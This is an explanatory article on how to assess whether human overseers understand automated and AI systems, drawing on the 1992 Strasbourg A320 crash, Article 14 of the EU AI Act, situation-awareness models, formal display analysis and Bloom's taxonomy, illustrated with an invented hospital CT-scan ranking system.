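# Measuring human operators' understanding of automated systems and their competence in oversight

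## What oversight is and what it asks a person to understand

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an automated system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Pilots do this with autopilots, plant operators with control systems, and hospital staff with software that reads or sorts medical scans. Whoever assigns these overseers needs to know whether they understand the system well enough, which is hard to measure. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand what those systems can and cannot do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement in AI-driven decisions.

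### The Strasbourg accident

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot was flying the descent and was probably following the settings the crew had entered.

The A320's autopilot could hold a descent at either an angle, set in degrees, or a vertical speed, set in feet per minute. A push-button switched between the two modes, but the pilot set the number for both with the same knob and read it in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The published approach required a descent of roughly 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300.

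Nobody knows for certain why. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) calls it "quite probable" that the crew either misunderstood which vertical mode was active or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control unit malfunctioned. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses "highly probable" at one point, which is stronger than the official report's wording.

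They were much surer that the crew did not notice. In every scenario they retained, the pilots missed a descent four times too fast, an abnormal nose-down attitude and a rising airspeed. By their reconstruction, the vertical-speed reading must have been amber for about the last 40 seconds. With 28 seconds left, the captain saw that the airspeed was high and extended the airbrakes without asking why the aircraft was accelerating. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the approach path after a late change of plan.

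Both pilots held the required licences and ratings and had received favourable assessments in their periodic checks in 1990 and 1991, so calling them incompetent would be too simple. But they were new to the aircraft. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61, and the Commission of Investigation cited an estimate that pilots need some 800 hours to form a clear idea of how much they know about a new-generation aircraft. It also pointed to poor communication between the two men, the lack of a ground-proximity alarm and the design of the controls. A better grasp of the autopilot might have saved the flight, but so might a better display. According to the FAA, later A320s show the same vertical speed as "-3300".

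### Overseeing is not approving

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI systems as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using a system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it. A nurse who happens to spot a strange result is therefore not exercising oversight, even though spotting it is helpful.

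On this account, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. It can do this through handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, or through error detection, where a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. The most demanding form is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that human and system together do better than either would alone. These forms require different kinds of understanding. Someone taking over a failing system mainly needs to know what is happening now. For synergy, the person also needs to know when the system is more likely to be right than they are, because an overseer who overrides everything will override the correct outputs along with the errors.

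In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system that ranks head CT scans by suspected bleeding, so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. The maker has validated the system only for adult scans taken without contrast, the dye that makes blood vessels stand out. The hospital assigns an overseer, who can re-rank a scan, disregard the ranking or switch the system off. The main danger is delay. If the system ranks a scan with a bleed thirtieth, the patient may wait a long time before anyone looks at the scan.

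This overseer does not approve each ranking, and if she does nothing, the ranking stands. When a procedure requires a person's approval, by contrast, nothing happens until that person acts. For example, EU law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, bars an organisation using remote biometric identification from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These verifiers see every match, but the CT overseer must first notice that a scan deserves a second look. A test that gave her only the suspicious scans would skip the hardest part of her job.

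One person can hold both roles. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its individual errors and also reports patterns of error to the people responsible for the whole system. Combining the roles causes problems if they conflict. For example, a recruiter whose job is to invite only the best candidates may do a poor job of ensuring that the software selecting them is fair.

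### Understanding is one condition of four

Knowing how a system works is not enough to oversee it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only the appearance of power. So does the right to re-rank scans in a department where everyone ignores the new order.
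- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the decision at hand, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what would follow.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep undermines this, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might understand it perfectly and use that understanding to push down applicants of colour.

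Understanding belongs under epistemic access. A written exam on the CT system therefore bears on only part of one condition, because epistemic access covers the system's current state as well as its general workings. Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a condition, but they say it makes the conditions easier to meet, because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for mitigating a risk. If nobody has equipped an overseer to understand the system, she is therefore not responsible, in this sense, for errors she could not have recognised. A hospital that measures her understanding before giving her the role also learns whether it can fairly hold her accountable.

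The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, not from empirical findings. The argument deliberately leaves open how much knowledge counts as "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different amounts. That is reasonable as philosophy, but an assessor who has to set a pass mark must work out the amount from the task.

### What Article 14(4) covers

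Article 14(4) of the AI Act gives a more concrete list. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". This duty concerns how the provider designs and delivers the system, while other parts of the Act cover the duties of the organisation that uses it. Still, anyone writing an assessment can read the five items as a list of abilities, which are of quite different kinds.

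| Provision | What the overseer must be able to do | Kind of ability | The CT overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a), first part | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations | Knowledge | Knows that the validation excludes children and contrast scans |
| (a), second part | Monitor operation and detect anomalies | Momentary awareness | Notices that tonight's list rates nearly every scan as urgent |
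| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs | Knowledge, plus awareness of one's own conduct | Realises that she has not questioned a ranking all night |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Judgement based on knowledge | Reads a low rank as "less suspicious", not as "no bleed" |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Judgement, then action | Decides to ignore the rank of a child's scan and moves the scan up |
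| (e) | Intervene in the operation or stop the system safely | Action | Switches the ranking off without losing the list of scans |

The third column is an interpretation, since the Act itself does not sort the abilities. Point (a) is the most likely to mislead an assessor, because it combines something a person can learn in a classroom with something she can only do on shift. A good score on the first is weak evidence that she can do the second.

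Point (b) is odd because, as Sterz and colleagues observe, it singles out one psychological effect when exhaustion, motivation and other biases matter too. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, an overseer may be able to define automation bias but have a schedule that leaves her no time to check anything.

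The text also has gaps. It has little that corresponds to fitting intentions, and its list doesn't mention the system's input, which Sterz and colleagues think can matter as much as its output. That omission is serious in the CT case because the system's known limits all concern input, namely whose head is scanned and whether there is contrast in the blood. An assessor can include input under "limitations" in point (a), and probably should.

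### Lasting knowledge and momentary awareness

The most important distinction for measurement is between a mental model and situation awareness. A mental model is a person's lasting picture of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. It can stay much the same for months. Situation awareness is their grasp of what is happening at the moment, and it can go out of date in seconds. Researchers commonly divide it into perceiving what is happening, comprehending it and projecting what comes next.

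A person can have either without the other. About five minutes before the crash, the Strasbourg captain correctly converted the 5.5 per cent slope on his chart into an angle of 3.3 degrees. During the descent he remarked that they would have to watch that it did not descend, yet the Commission of Investigation concluded that he was unaware of the rate of descent, since it could not otherwise explain why he did not react at once. He knew the right path but did not know he had left it, so a written question about the approach angle would not have revealed the problem. (How well he understood the two autopilot modes is harder to say.) The CT overseer could have the opposite problem. She could notice that a scan near the bottom of the list belongs to a six-year-old and see no reason for concern, because she never learned that the validation covered only adults.

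An operator's mental model and awareness affect each other. Nobody can check a system continuously, so an operator has to assume that it behaves as their model predicts between checks. The Commission of Investigation called this assumption "confidence" and pointed out that too much of it leads to too little monitoring, while too little overloads the operator with checks. An operator's picture of the situation can also be very resistant to signals that contradict it. So a sound mental model helps an operator decide where to look, but a mistaken belief about the current settings can stop them from looking.

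### Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to spend one's attention elsewhere, and Sterz and colleagues note that the bias becomes likely in this situation. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The CT overseer who has watched the ranking succeed for weeks stops opening the scans at the bottom. Better software makes this worse in one respect, because she sees fewer errors to remind her that they occur.

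The out-of-the-loop problem is a different failure, in which a person who watches a task instead of doing it loses track of its current state and, over a longer period, may lose the skill to take over again. Gaube and colleagues write that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that reduced practice and missing feedback erode expertise. The Strasbourg accident fits this description better than it fits automation bias in the narrow sense. In the scenarios that the Commission of Investigation thought probable, the pilots had handed the vertical path over to the autopilot entirely and stopped following what it did, rather than accepting wrong advice from it.

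An exam before the first shift can detect neither problem, because both develop during the work.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measure's scores are across items, raters or occasions. Suppose two examiners watch the same recording of the CT overseer at work, and one gives her 8 points out of 10 and the other gives her 4. The hospital can learn very little about her from these scores because they depend so much on who gave them.

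Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. A quiz on the user manual might give the same overseer 9 out of 10 every time she takes it (again illustrative). The quiz would be highly reliable, but it could still be a poor measure of whether she would notice a child's scan moving down the list at three in the morning, even if it measured her knowledge of the system's limits well. So it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what conclusion the score is meant to support.

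Competence is harder to measure in oversight than in most jobs. The purpose of oversight is to reduce harm, but serious harm should be rare, and an overseer may go a long time without meeting a case in which she could have prevented it. Assessors therefore measure something else, such as knowledge, awareness or performance in a simulation, and need evidence that this substitute is a valid measure of performance in real oversight. The Strasbourg pilots had good reports from their periodic checks, but those reports don't show whether the checks had much to do with monitoring an A320's autopilot on a rarely flown type of approach.

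## Listing what the overseer must be aware of

Article 14(4) lists abilities, but not the facts that the overseer of a particular system must know, so an assessor has to work out those facts before writing any test questions. The most widely used starting point is Mica Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness.

### Endsley's three levels

Endsley treats the three parts of situation awareness as levels. Perception (Level 1) means noticing the relevant elements of a situation and their current state. Comprehension (Level 2) means understanding what those elements together mean for one's goals. Projection (Level 3) means predicting what they will do in the near future. On the descent towards Strasbourg, a fully aware pilot would have noticed the vertical speed, realised it was far too high for the approach, and foreseen that the aircraft would hit the ground well before the runway.

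A person's goals determine which elements are relevant. A billing clerk and the CT overseer could need entirely different information from the same list of scans. But an alarm can also draw a person's attention to something she wasn't looking for, and may give her a new goal.

Mental models matter most at the higher levels. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so a novice struggles to combine many readings into a picture of the situation. An experienced operator recognises the situation as a familiar type and uses her mental model to work out what it means and how it is likely to develop. The levels don't have to occur in order, since a projection can lead to a perception. For example, an overseer who expects the queue to grow after midnight will check its length at midnight.

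Endsley separates awareness from decision and action. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, point out that forming a picture of the world does not change it, and that operators sometimes decide badly even when their awareness is excellent. The separation is useful to an assessor because the same inaction can have different causes. Suppose the CT overseer leaves a child's scan at the bottom of the list. She may not have seen it, she may have seen it without knowing that it mattered, or she may have known but believed that only a radiologist could move it. More training on the system's limits would help only if she didn't know them.

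It also guards against circular reasoning. In 1995, the psychologist John Flach warned that investigators can infer a loss of awareness from a wrong response and then explain the wrong response by the loss of awareness. To avoid this, an assessor has to measure awareness independently of the response, for instance by halting a simulation and asking the operator questions.

### Awareness of the automation itself

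An overseer needs to be aware of the automation as well as its surroundings, such as terrain and weather in aviation. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) proposes that research on this awareness consider an AI system's status, assignments and goals, the progress of its tasks, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the task and its projected actions. This list is a research agenda and hasn't been tested as a checklist. Endsley chaired the committee that wrote the report, so its use of her model isn't independent support for the model.

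Two groups have sorted such items into levels that correspond to Endsley's: what the system is doing, why it is doing it, and what it will do next. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It derives the levels of explanation from what the user needs to know. At Level 3, the user should be able to tell what the system would do if circumstances changed.

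Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory developed a model in 2014 for people who work with robots and other artificial agents. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises its three levels as the agent's current actions and plans (Level 1), its reasoning (Level 2) and its projection of future outcomes (Level 3).

The frameworks differ most at Level 3. A robot that displays the expected arrival time for its chosen route gives the operator a projection in Chen's sense. The operator may still not know how the robot would behave in fog, which is the kind of prediction Sanneman and Shah mean. The CT overseer needs both kinds. She has to estimate when somebody will read a scan that the system has just ranked thirtieth, and anticipate that the system may misrank the next child's scan too.

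In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel applied Sanneman and Shah's levels to self-driving cars and suggested that Levels 1 and 2 are perhaps more essential for the car's users, who care mainly about the scene they are passing through. That seems right for passengers, but an overseer needs to know in advance which inputs the system will handle badly.

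Chen and colleagues also treat transparency as a quality of the interface, so their levels describe what a display should show. But an overseer may never read the reasons a display shows, and those reasons may be wrong. Atakishiyev and colleagues asked LLaVA, an AI model that answers questions about images, about five traffic scenes. It seemed to explain the car's actions correctly in response to ordinary questions, but failed on deliberately misleading ones. In a review, DST Group, an Australian defence research body, also found only five studies that had tested what happens when designers vary the level of transparency. An assessor should therefore write each requirement as something the person must know, and check separately whether the display provides it.

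### Goal-directed task analysis

Endsley's goal-directed task analysis turns the levels into a list for a particular job. The National Academies note that researchers have used such systematic methods extensively, including in military aviation and in command and control. The analyst proceeds as follows.

1. Interview experienced people about their goals, and arrange the goals from the overall purpose down to specific subgoals. "Find scans ranked too low" is a goal, while "scroll through the list" is only a way of pursuing it on one particular screen.
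2. Under each subgoal, write down the decisions the person has to make, phrased as questions.
3. For each decision, ask what the person would ideally want to know, and sort the answers into the three levels. The word "ideally" matters, because a list of what people use today will reproduce the gaps in today's display.
4. Show the result to other experienced people and correct it.

Interviews are unlikely to reveal everything an overseer must be aware of, because people do some of their work without thinking about it. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) uses fieldwork to decide what an AI system in aircraft maintenance should explain to its users. It recommends combining several methods, such as observing people at work, asking them to think aloud and interviewing them about recordings of their work. It also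 separates the demands of the workplace from how people actually meet them. For the hospital, the demands would include the number of radiologists on duty at night. Observation might show that an experienced person reads the referral note before opening the image.

This method is difficult to apply to a new AI system because no one has experience overseeing it. The hospital could interview radiologists who used to sort the scans themselves and engineers who know the system's typical errors, but neither group has done the overseer's job. The hospital will need to revise its first list after a few months of use.

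The CT overseer's overall goal is that no patient comes to harm because the ranking delayed a scan. To achieve it, she must find individual scans the system has ranked too low, recognise when the ranking as a whole has gone wrong, and intervene without causing new delays.

To catch scans ranked too low, the overseer must decide whether to leave a scan where it is. She needs to know the patient's age, whether the scan used contrast, the scan's rank and how long it has waited. She must combine the age with what she knows about the validation to realise that the rank of a child's scan is not a reliable guide to its urgency. Then she must estimate how long the scan will wait if she does nothing. If it is thirtieth and the radiologists read ten scans an hour (illustrative numbers), they will reach it in about three hours. The wait could be longer, because any new scan that the system rates as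 urgent will go ahead of it.

The same procedure for the other subgoals produces the rest of the list.

| Level | What the CT overseer must be aware of | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The patient's age and whether the scan used contrast | Is this a scan the maker validated the system for? |
| 1. Perception | Each scan's rank and how long it has waited | Does any scan need attention now? |
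| 1. Perception | Whether the system is still analysing new scans | Can I use the ranking at all? |
| 2. Comprehension | That a scan outside the validation has a rank that is no reliable guide to urgency | Should I disregard this rank? |
| 2. Comprehension | That a low rank conflicts with other evidence, such as a referral note about a bad fall | Should I move this scan up? |
| 2. Comprehension | That an odd pattern in the list points to a fault and not just to a busy night | Should I stop relying on the whole list? |
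| 3. Projection | How long a low-ranked scan will wait if nobody intervenes | Can this scan stay where it is? |
| 3. Projection | How the system is likely to rank the next scan of a kind it handles badly | Which arrivals should I check myself? |
| 3. Projection | What will happen to the order and the waiting times if she switches the ranking off | Should I switch it off now, or move a few scans by hand? |

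The table leaves out the overseer's condition. The National Academies think people need to be aware of their own ability to do the task, including the effects of fatigue, workload and insufficient training, and Article 14(4)(b) requires awareness of the tendency to over-rely on the system. A tenth row could cover both by recording how long it has been since she last opened a low-ranked scan, and why. This row belongs on the list even though its answer is harder to check than a patient's age.

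### Checking whether the display makes awareness possible

Goal-directed task analysis identifies what the overseer must know, but not whether she can know it. To check this, an analyst can describe the system as a set of states and transitions, write down what the overseer sees in each state, and look for states that she needs to tell apart but can't.

*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) develops a formal version of this check. At any moment, the operator, the machine and the environment each have a state, and the operator's state contains only the information available to her. She can't distinguish two situations that leave her with the same information. She knows something only if it is true in every situation she can't distinguish from the actual one.

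Suppose the CT system has the following states.

| State | What is happening | Message on the screen | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The system analyses each new scan and ranks it | "List ready" | Yes |
| B | The analysis has stalled, and new scans join the bottom of the list | "List ready" | No |
| C | The overseer has switched the ranking off, and the list is in order of arrival | "Ranking off" | Yes |

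The system moves from A to B when a server fails, and back to A when the server recovers. The overseer can move it to C from either state. If *d(s)* is what she sees in state *s*, then she knows a fact *p* in state *s* if and only if *p* is true in every state *t* for which *d(t) = d(s)*. The screen shows the same message in A and B, and "the analysis has stalled" is false in A, so in B she can't know that it has stalled. In A she can't know that the system is working, because that is false in B. She probably believes that it is working, and most of the time she will be right.

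She could not work it out for certain from the list itself. A new scan at the bottom might be an unsuspicious one, and ten in a row there would be odd but would still not prove anything. A full analysis therefore compares whole histories of what she has seen, not just single screens.

Displaying how long the oldest unanalysed scan has been waiting would help her tell the states apart, because in B that number keeps growing. She still couldn't tell them apart for the first few minutes. Displaying the time of the latest analysis wouldn't help on a quiet night, when that time may be an hour old because no scans have arrived.

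This is an example of mode confusion, a mismatch between the operator's mental model of a machine and its actual state. Wang and Pinto list several design flaws that can lead to it, and the move from A to B has two of them: the operator didn't command the mode change, and there is a lack of feedback when it happens.

Moses and Shamo set two standards for an operator's knowledge. It is *sound* if everything she thinks she knows is true, and *adequate* if she also recognises every unacceptable state. They imagine an aircraft with a single indicator that shows either "wheels up" or "not up". The pilot sees "not up" both when the wheels are locked down and while they are still moving, so her knowledge isn't adequate for landing.

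Moses and Shamo apply the same reasoning to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready, just as it would have after a successful correction. Moses and Shamo prove that no operator could have both sound and adequate knowledge with this interface, however well she reasoned. If a hospital had tested its operators on this fault, all of them should have failed, and the results would not have measured their competence. An assessor should therefore do the formal check before testing anyone.

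Moses and Shamo's basic definition assumes that the operator knows every logical consequence of what she knows. They therefore add a more limited kind of knowledge, in which she starts with what the display shows, adds the conclusions she draws automatically, and then applies the rules in her mental model once. The CT overseer reads "age 6", sees at once that the patient is a child, and applies the rule that a child's rank is unreliable. But she can't use the conclusion of one rule to trigger another. If she has learned separately that the validation didn't cover children and that ranks are unreliable for patients it didn't cover, she won't conclude that a child's rank is unreliable. Moses and Shamo don't claim that people really reason this way, and many people could combine those two rules. But an operator on a busy shift might not, which is a reason to teach her the conclusion about children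 directly.

The method also extends to quantities that change continuously. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) equates perception with being able to reconstruct the quantities that matter for the task, comprehension with being able to understand the displayed values and their rates of change, and projection with being able to reconstruct how fast the task quantities are changing. In the paper's example, a robot moves along a line and has to stay above a minimum speed. A display of its position is sufficient because the operator can work out the speed from changes in position, but a display of its acceleration is not, because the operator doesn't know the robot's initial speed.

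To test this in general, Vinod and colleagues count how many independent dimensions of the system's state the operator can reconstruct from a display. If adding the task-relevant quantity leaves the count unchanged, the operator could already work it out from the display. Adding a speedometer leaves the count at 3 for the position display but raises it from 1 to 2 for the acceleration display. They assume that the operator can do these calculations in her head, so the method can show that a display is inadequate but not that she understands an adequate one.

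Formal methods suit some rows of the CT table much better than others. Whether the system is still analysing scans involves only a few modes, but a mistaken rank for one patient involves no change of mode, and nobody can list in advance the images that a machine-learning system will misjudge. Wang and Pinto found very little work that models the knowledge and beliefs of human operators, and few tools for checking such models. They mention a proposal to build a model of an operator's beliefs from questionnaires and refine it until it is the smallest one that is still safe, but add that extracting an accurate mental model from a person remains difficult.

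### Objections to the idea of situation awareness

The requirements table assumes that awareness is a state of one person's knowledge and that an assessor can list its contents in advance. Critics have disputed each part of this assumption, and Endsley answered many of them in a 2015 article.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots lose track of autopilot modes, argued in 1995 that "situation awareness" is just a label for a variety of mental activities. They also argued that trying to determine its most important contents is futile, because the significance of any piece of data depends on the context. Endsley replies that the term refers to the state of knowledge that results. She calls the processes that produce it situation assessment, and says they can vary from person to person and still lead to the same state. As for context, her analysis ties each requirement to a goal,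 and goals change with the situation.

Her reply on processes is convincing, at least for writing a test, because an assessor can ask whether the overseer knows that a scan is a child's without asking how the overseer found out. Her reply on context is weaker. Even when the goal is the same, the time a scan has waited matters a great deal with forty scans in the queue but hardly at all with three. If Sarter and Woods are right, the table should list activities, such as comparing ranks with referral notes, and an assessor should judge them within a specific scenario. A smaller change would be to add to each row the circumstances in which it becomes important.

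Wang and Pinto describe a related complaint that situation awareness is a "folk" model with more common-sense appeal than scientific basis. Defenders of the concept point to a large body of experiments and computational models. Wang and Pinto consider it useful for engineering, though hard to define precisely. That is enough to justify using it to list what an overseer must be aware of, but using it to score people's awareness requires further evidence that the score predicts how well they perform.

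Kip Smith and Peter Hancock argued, also in 1995, that perception and expectation form a cycle in which what a person knows directs where she looks, and what she finds there changes what she knows. They see awareness as a way of engaging with the environment, not a stock of facts that one can inspect at a single moment. Endsley answers that her model already includes the cycle, since goals, expectations and mental models guide attention and new information revises them. She also denies that her levels are a fixed sequence of steps. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, but a table of nine separate facts does leave out the cycle. Smith and Hancock's view would add requirements about searching. For example, an overseer who finds one child's scan near the bottom of the list should know to look for others, and an assessor would have to follow her for several minutes to see whether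 she does.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues go further and attribute awareness to the whole system of people and tools. Their view draws on distributed cognition, the idea that thinking isn't confined to individual minds. Information is spread across displays, documents and people in different roles, and each piece must reach whoever needs it at the right time. In the hospital, the technician knows that a patient received contrast and the scan's record contains the same fact, but the overseer may need it only when she considers that scan.

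Endsley objects that a display can hold information but can't be aware of it, and that a warning helps only if someone reads it. In her own account of teams, each member must have the awareness that their responsibilities require. By this standard, the team has failed if the radiologist knows that the ranking has stalled and the overseer doesn't.

Under Stanton and Salmon's view, the table would have another column for who or what holds each piece of information and how it reaches the overseer. That column would be useful whichever side is right. If the technician always calls about contrast scans, the overseer doesn't need to check every record for contrast. But she does need to know that the lack of a call may mean either that there are no contrast scans or that tonight's technician is new and doesn't know about the arrangement.

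## Setting the depth of understanding with educational taxonomies

The list of what the CT overseer must be aware of doesn't specify how well she must know each item. She might recite that the maker validated the system only for adult scans without contrast, and still not think of it when a scan outside that group appears in her worklist. Teachers who write exams have a similar problem, and many use Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning objectives by what the learner must be able to do with the material.

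### Bloom's taxonomy and its revision

Benjamin Bloom worked on examinations at the University of Chicago and wanted universities to share test questions, which required them to agree on what each question measured. From 1949 he met about twice a year with measurement specialists from across the United States, and the group published its taxonomy in 1956. It had six categories, from simple to complex: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. The group assumed that students had to master each category before they could master the next.

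Lorin Anderson, David Krathwohl and others published a revision in 2001. Krathwohl, in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), explains the main change with the objective "remember the law of supply and demand". The verb names a mental process, and the noun names the knowledge it works on. The 1956 category "knowledge" had combined the two, since it covered both the subject matter and the act of recalling it. The revision separates them into two dimensions, which form a grid. One dimension consists of six processes:

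- Remember: retrieve relevant knowledge from long-term memory.
- Understand: work out the meaning of a message, for instance by interpreting, classifying, inferring or explaining.
- Apply: use a procedure in a given situation.
- Analyse: break material into parts and work out how they relate to each other and to the whole.
- Evaluate: make judgements based on criteria and standards.
- Create: put elements together into a new and coherent whole.

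The other dimension consists of four kinds of knowledge. Factual knowledge covers terms and details, and conceptual knowledge covers the categories, principles and models that connect them. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something and when to use which method. Metacognitive knowledge, which the revision added, is knowledge about thinking, including one's own.

The revision also turned the category names into verbs, renamed comprehension "understand", and moved synthesis to the top and renamed it "create". It relaxed the hierarchy so that categories can overlap.

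A teacher can place each objective in a cell of the grid and see which cells stay empty. Krathwohl does this for a school unit on British laws in colonial America and finds nothing in the rows for procedural and metacognitive knowledge. When analysts sorted curricula and tests with the 1956 taxonomy, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall. The hospital could sort its exam questions the same way before giving the exam.

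The 1956 group considered using the word "understand" and dropped it. As Krathwohl explains, teachers who wanted students to "really" understand something could mean anything from comprehension to synthesis. Article 14(4) of the AI Act has the same ambiguity, since it requires overseers to be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations. An assessor shouldn't assume that "understand" here refers only to the second level of the taxonomy.

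### One fact at five levels

The questions below all concern the limits of the CT system's validation. The cases and numbers are illustrative.

| Process | Kind of knowledge | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Factual | For which patients and scans has the maker validated the ranking? | Adults, without contrast |
| Understand | Conceptual | Why is a low rank weak evidence that a child has no bleed? | Nobody has shown that the ranking works for children, so the rank could be right or wrong |
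| Apply | Procedural | The scan ranked thirtieth belongs to a 45-year-old who received contrast. Show what you would do. | She disregards the rank and moves the scan up by the department's procedure |
| Analyse | Conceptual | Here are the records of six low-ranked scans. Which details affect whether you can rely on the rank? | Age and contrast do, and so does a missing age. A long wait makes a scan more urgent but doesn't make its rank less reliable |
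| Evaluate (checking) | Conceptual and procedural | Here is tonight's list of forty scans. Would you change anything? | She finds the scans outside the validation without any hint that they are there |
| Evaluate (critiquing) | Conceptual | A colleague wants to rely on the ranking for children because it put the last ten children with bleeds near the top. Is that a good reason? | No, because ten cases are too few |

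The last question requires a calculation. A system that ranked one in five such scans too low would still get ten in a row right about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

The "understand" question can reveal a mistake that the "remember" question can't. An overseer might recall the system's limits perfectly but think that "not validated for children" means it always ranks children too low. She might then conclude that a child at the top of the list must have a bleed.

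The level of a question depends on what the person has already learned. If her instructor discussed a 45-year-old with contrast in position thirty, she can answer the "apply" question from memory. Teaching can therefore conflict with assessment. Once an instructor has told her that a child's rank is unreliable, a question about a child's scan no longer tests whether she can work this out, and the assessor needs a different case, such as a record with no age.

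The wording can also lower the level of understanding that a question tests. She only has to apply a rule to answer "What would you do about the child's scan?", because the wording identifies the scan that matters. To answer the checking question, she has to find that scan herself.

### Which levels oversight demands

Recall is a poor target on its own, partly because a hospital can make much of it unnecessary. The hospital could put the validation limits on a card beside the screen, but the overseer would still have to notice which scans they affected. She still needs to remember facts that she has no time to look up or wouldn't think to look up.

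Most of an overseer's work falls under "evaluate". Seattle University's summary, *Bloom's Taxonomy (revised)* (2023), lists "detect", "monitor" and "test" among the verbs for checking. Article 14(4)(a) also uses "detect" and "monitor".

Gaube and colleagues write that overseers' knowledge and skills need to fit the oversight task, and the forms of oversight they describe seem to require different levels. Handover mainly requires applying a procedure correctly and quickly, while error detection requires evaluating outputs. Synergy also requires metacognitive knowledge, because the overseer has to compare the system's reliability with her own.

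Metacognitive knowledge is easy to test badly. Paul Pintrich, who helped write the revision, writes in the same journal issue as Krathwohl that knowing about one's own thinking differs from regulating it. The revision places only the knowledge in the metacognitive row and places self-monitoring under processes such as checking. An overseer who correctly defines automation bias shows only that she knows something about people in general. A better question is "At what point in a night shift are you most likely to stop opening low-ranked scans?", though even an accurate answer won't show that she notices when it happens.

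Pintrich also stresses that self-knowledge has to be accurate, because a student who wrongly thinks he understood a text won't reread it. Similarly, an overseer who wrongly believes she checks every child's scan has no reason to change her habits. The assessor could compare what she says with a log of the scans she opened.

The "create" level matters least on shift. Someone other than the overseer can write the procedure for nights when the ranking is off, but she may still have to think of possible causes herself when she meets an unfamiliar fault.

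*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist, which might include the item that the overseer "has received adequate training" to understand the system's capacities and limitations. Ticking this item gives evidence that the overseer was trained, but not that they understand the system at any level. The other is to have people oversee a system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly, which tests them at the "evaluate" level.

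### Knowing that and knowing how

An overseer could answer the written questions well and still act badly. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) divide understanding into comprehension (knowing that something is the case) and enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something). Each can be shallow or deep. They connect comprehension with the revised taxonomy's factual and conceptual knowledge, and enabledness with its procedural knowledge. They leave out metacognitive knowledge, which assessors of overseers need to include.

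One of their examples is a short computer program that prints a song counting down from 99 bottles. A person with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while someone with deep comprehension sees that it will wrongly print "1 bottles" near the end. A person with shallow enabledness can make the count start at 77, but restructuring the program and correcting the mistake takes deep enabledness. A CT overseer with shallow enabledness could move a scan when someone tells her to. With deep enabledness, she could also decide, on a night unlike any she has seen, whether to move a few scans or switch the ranking off.

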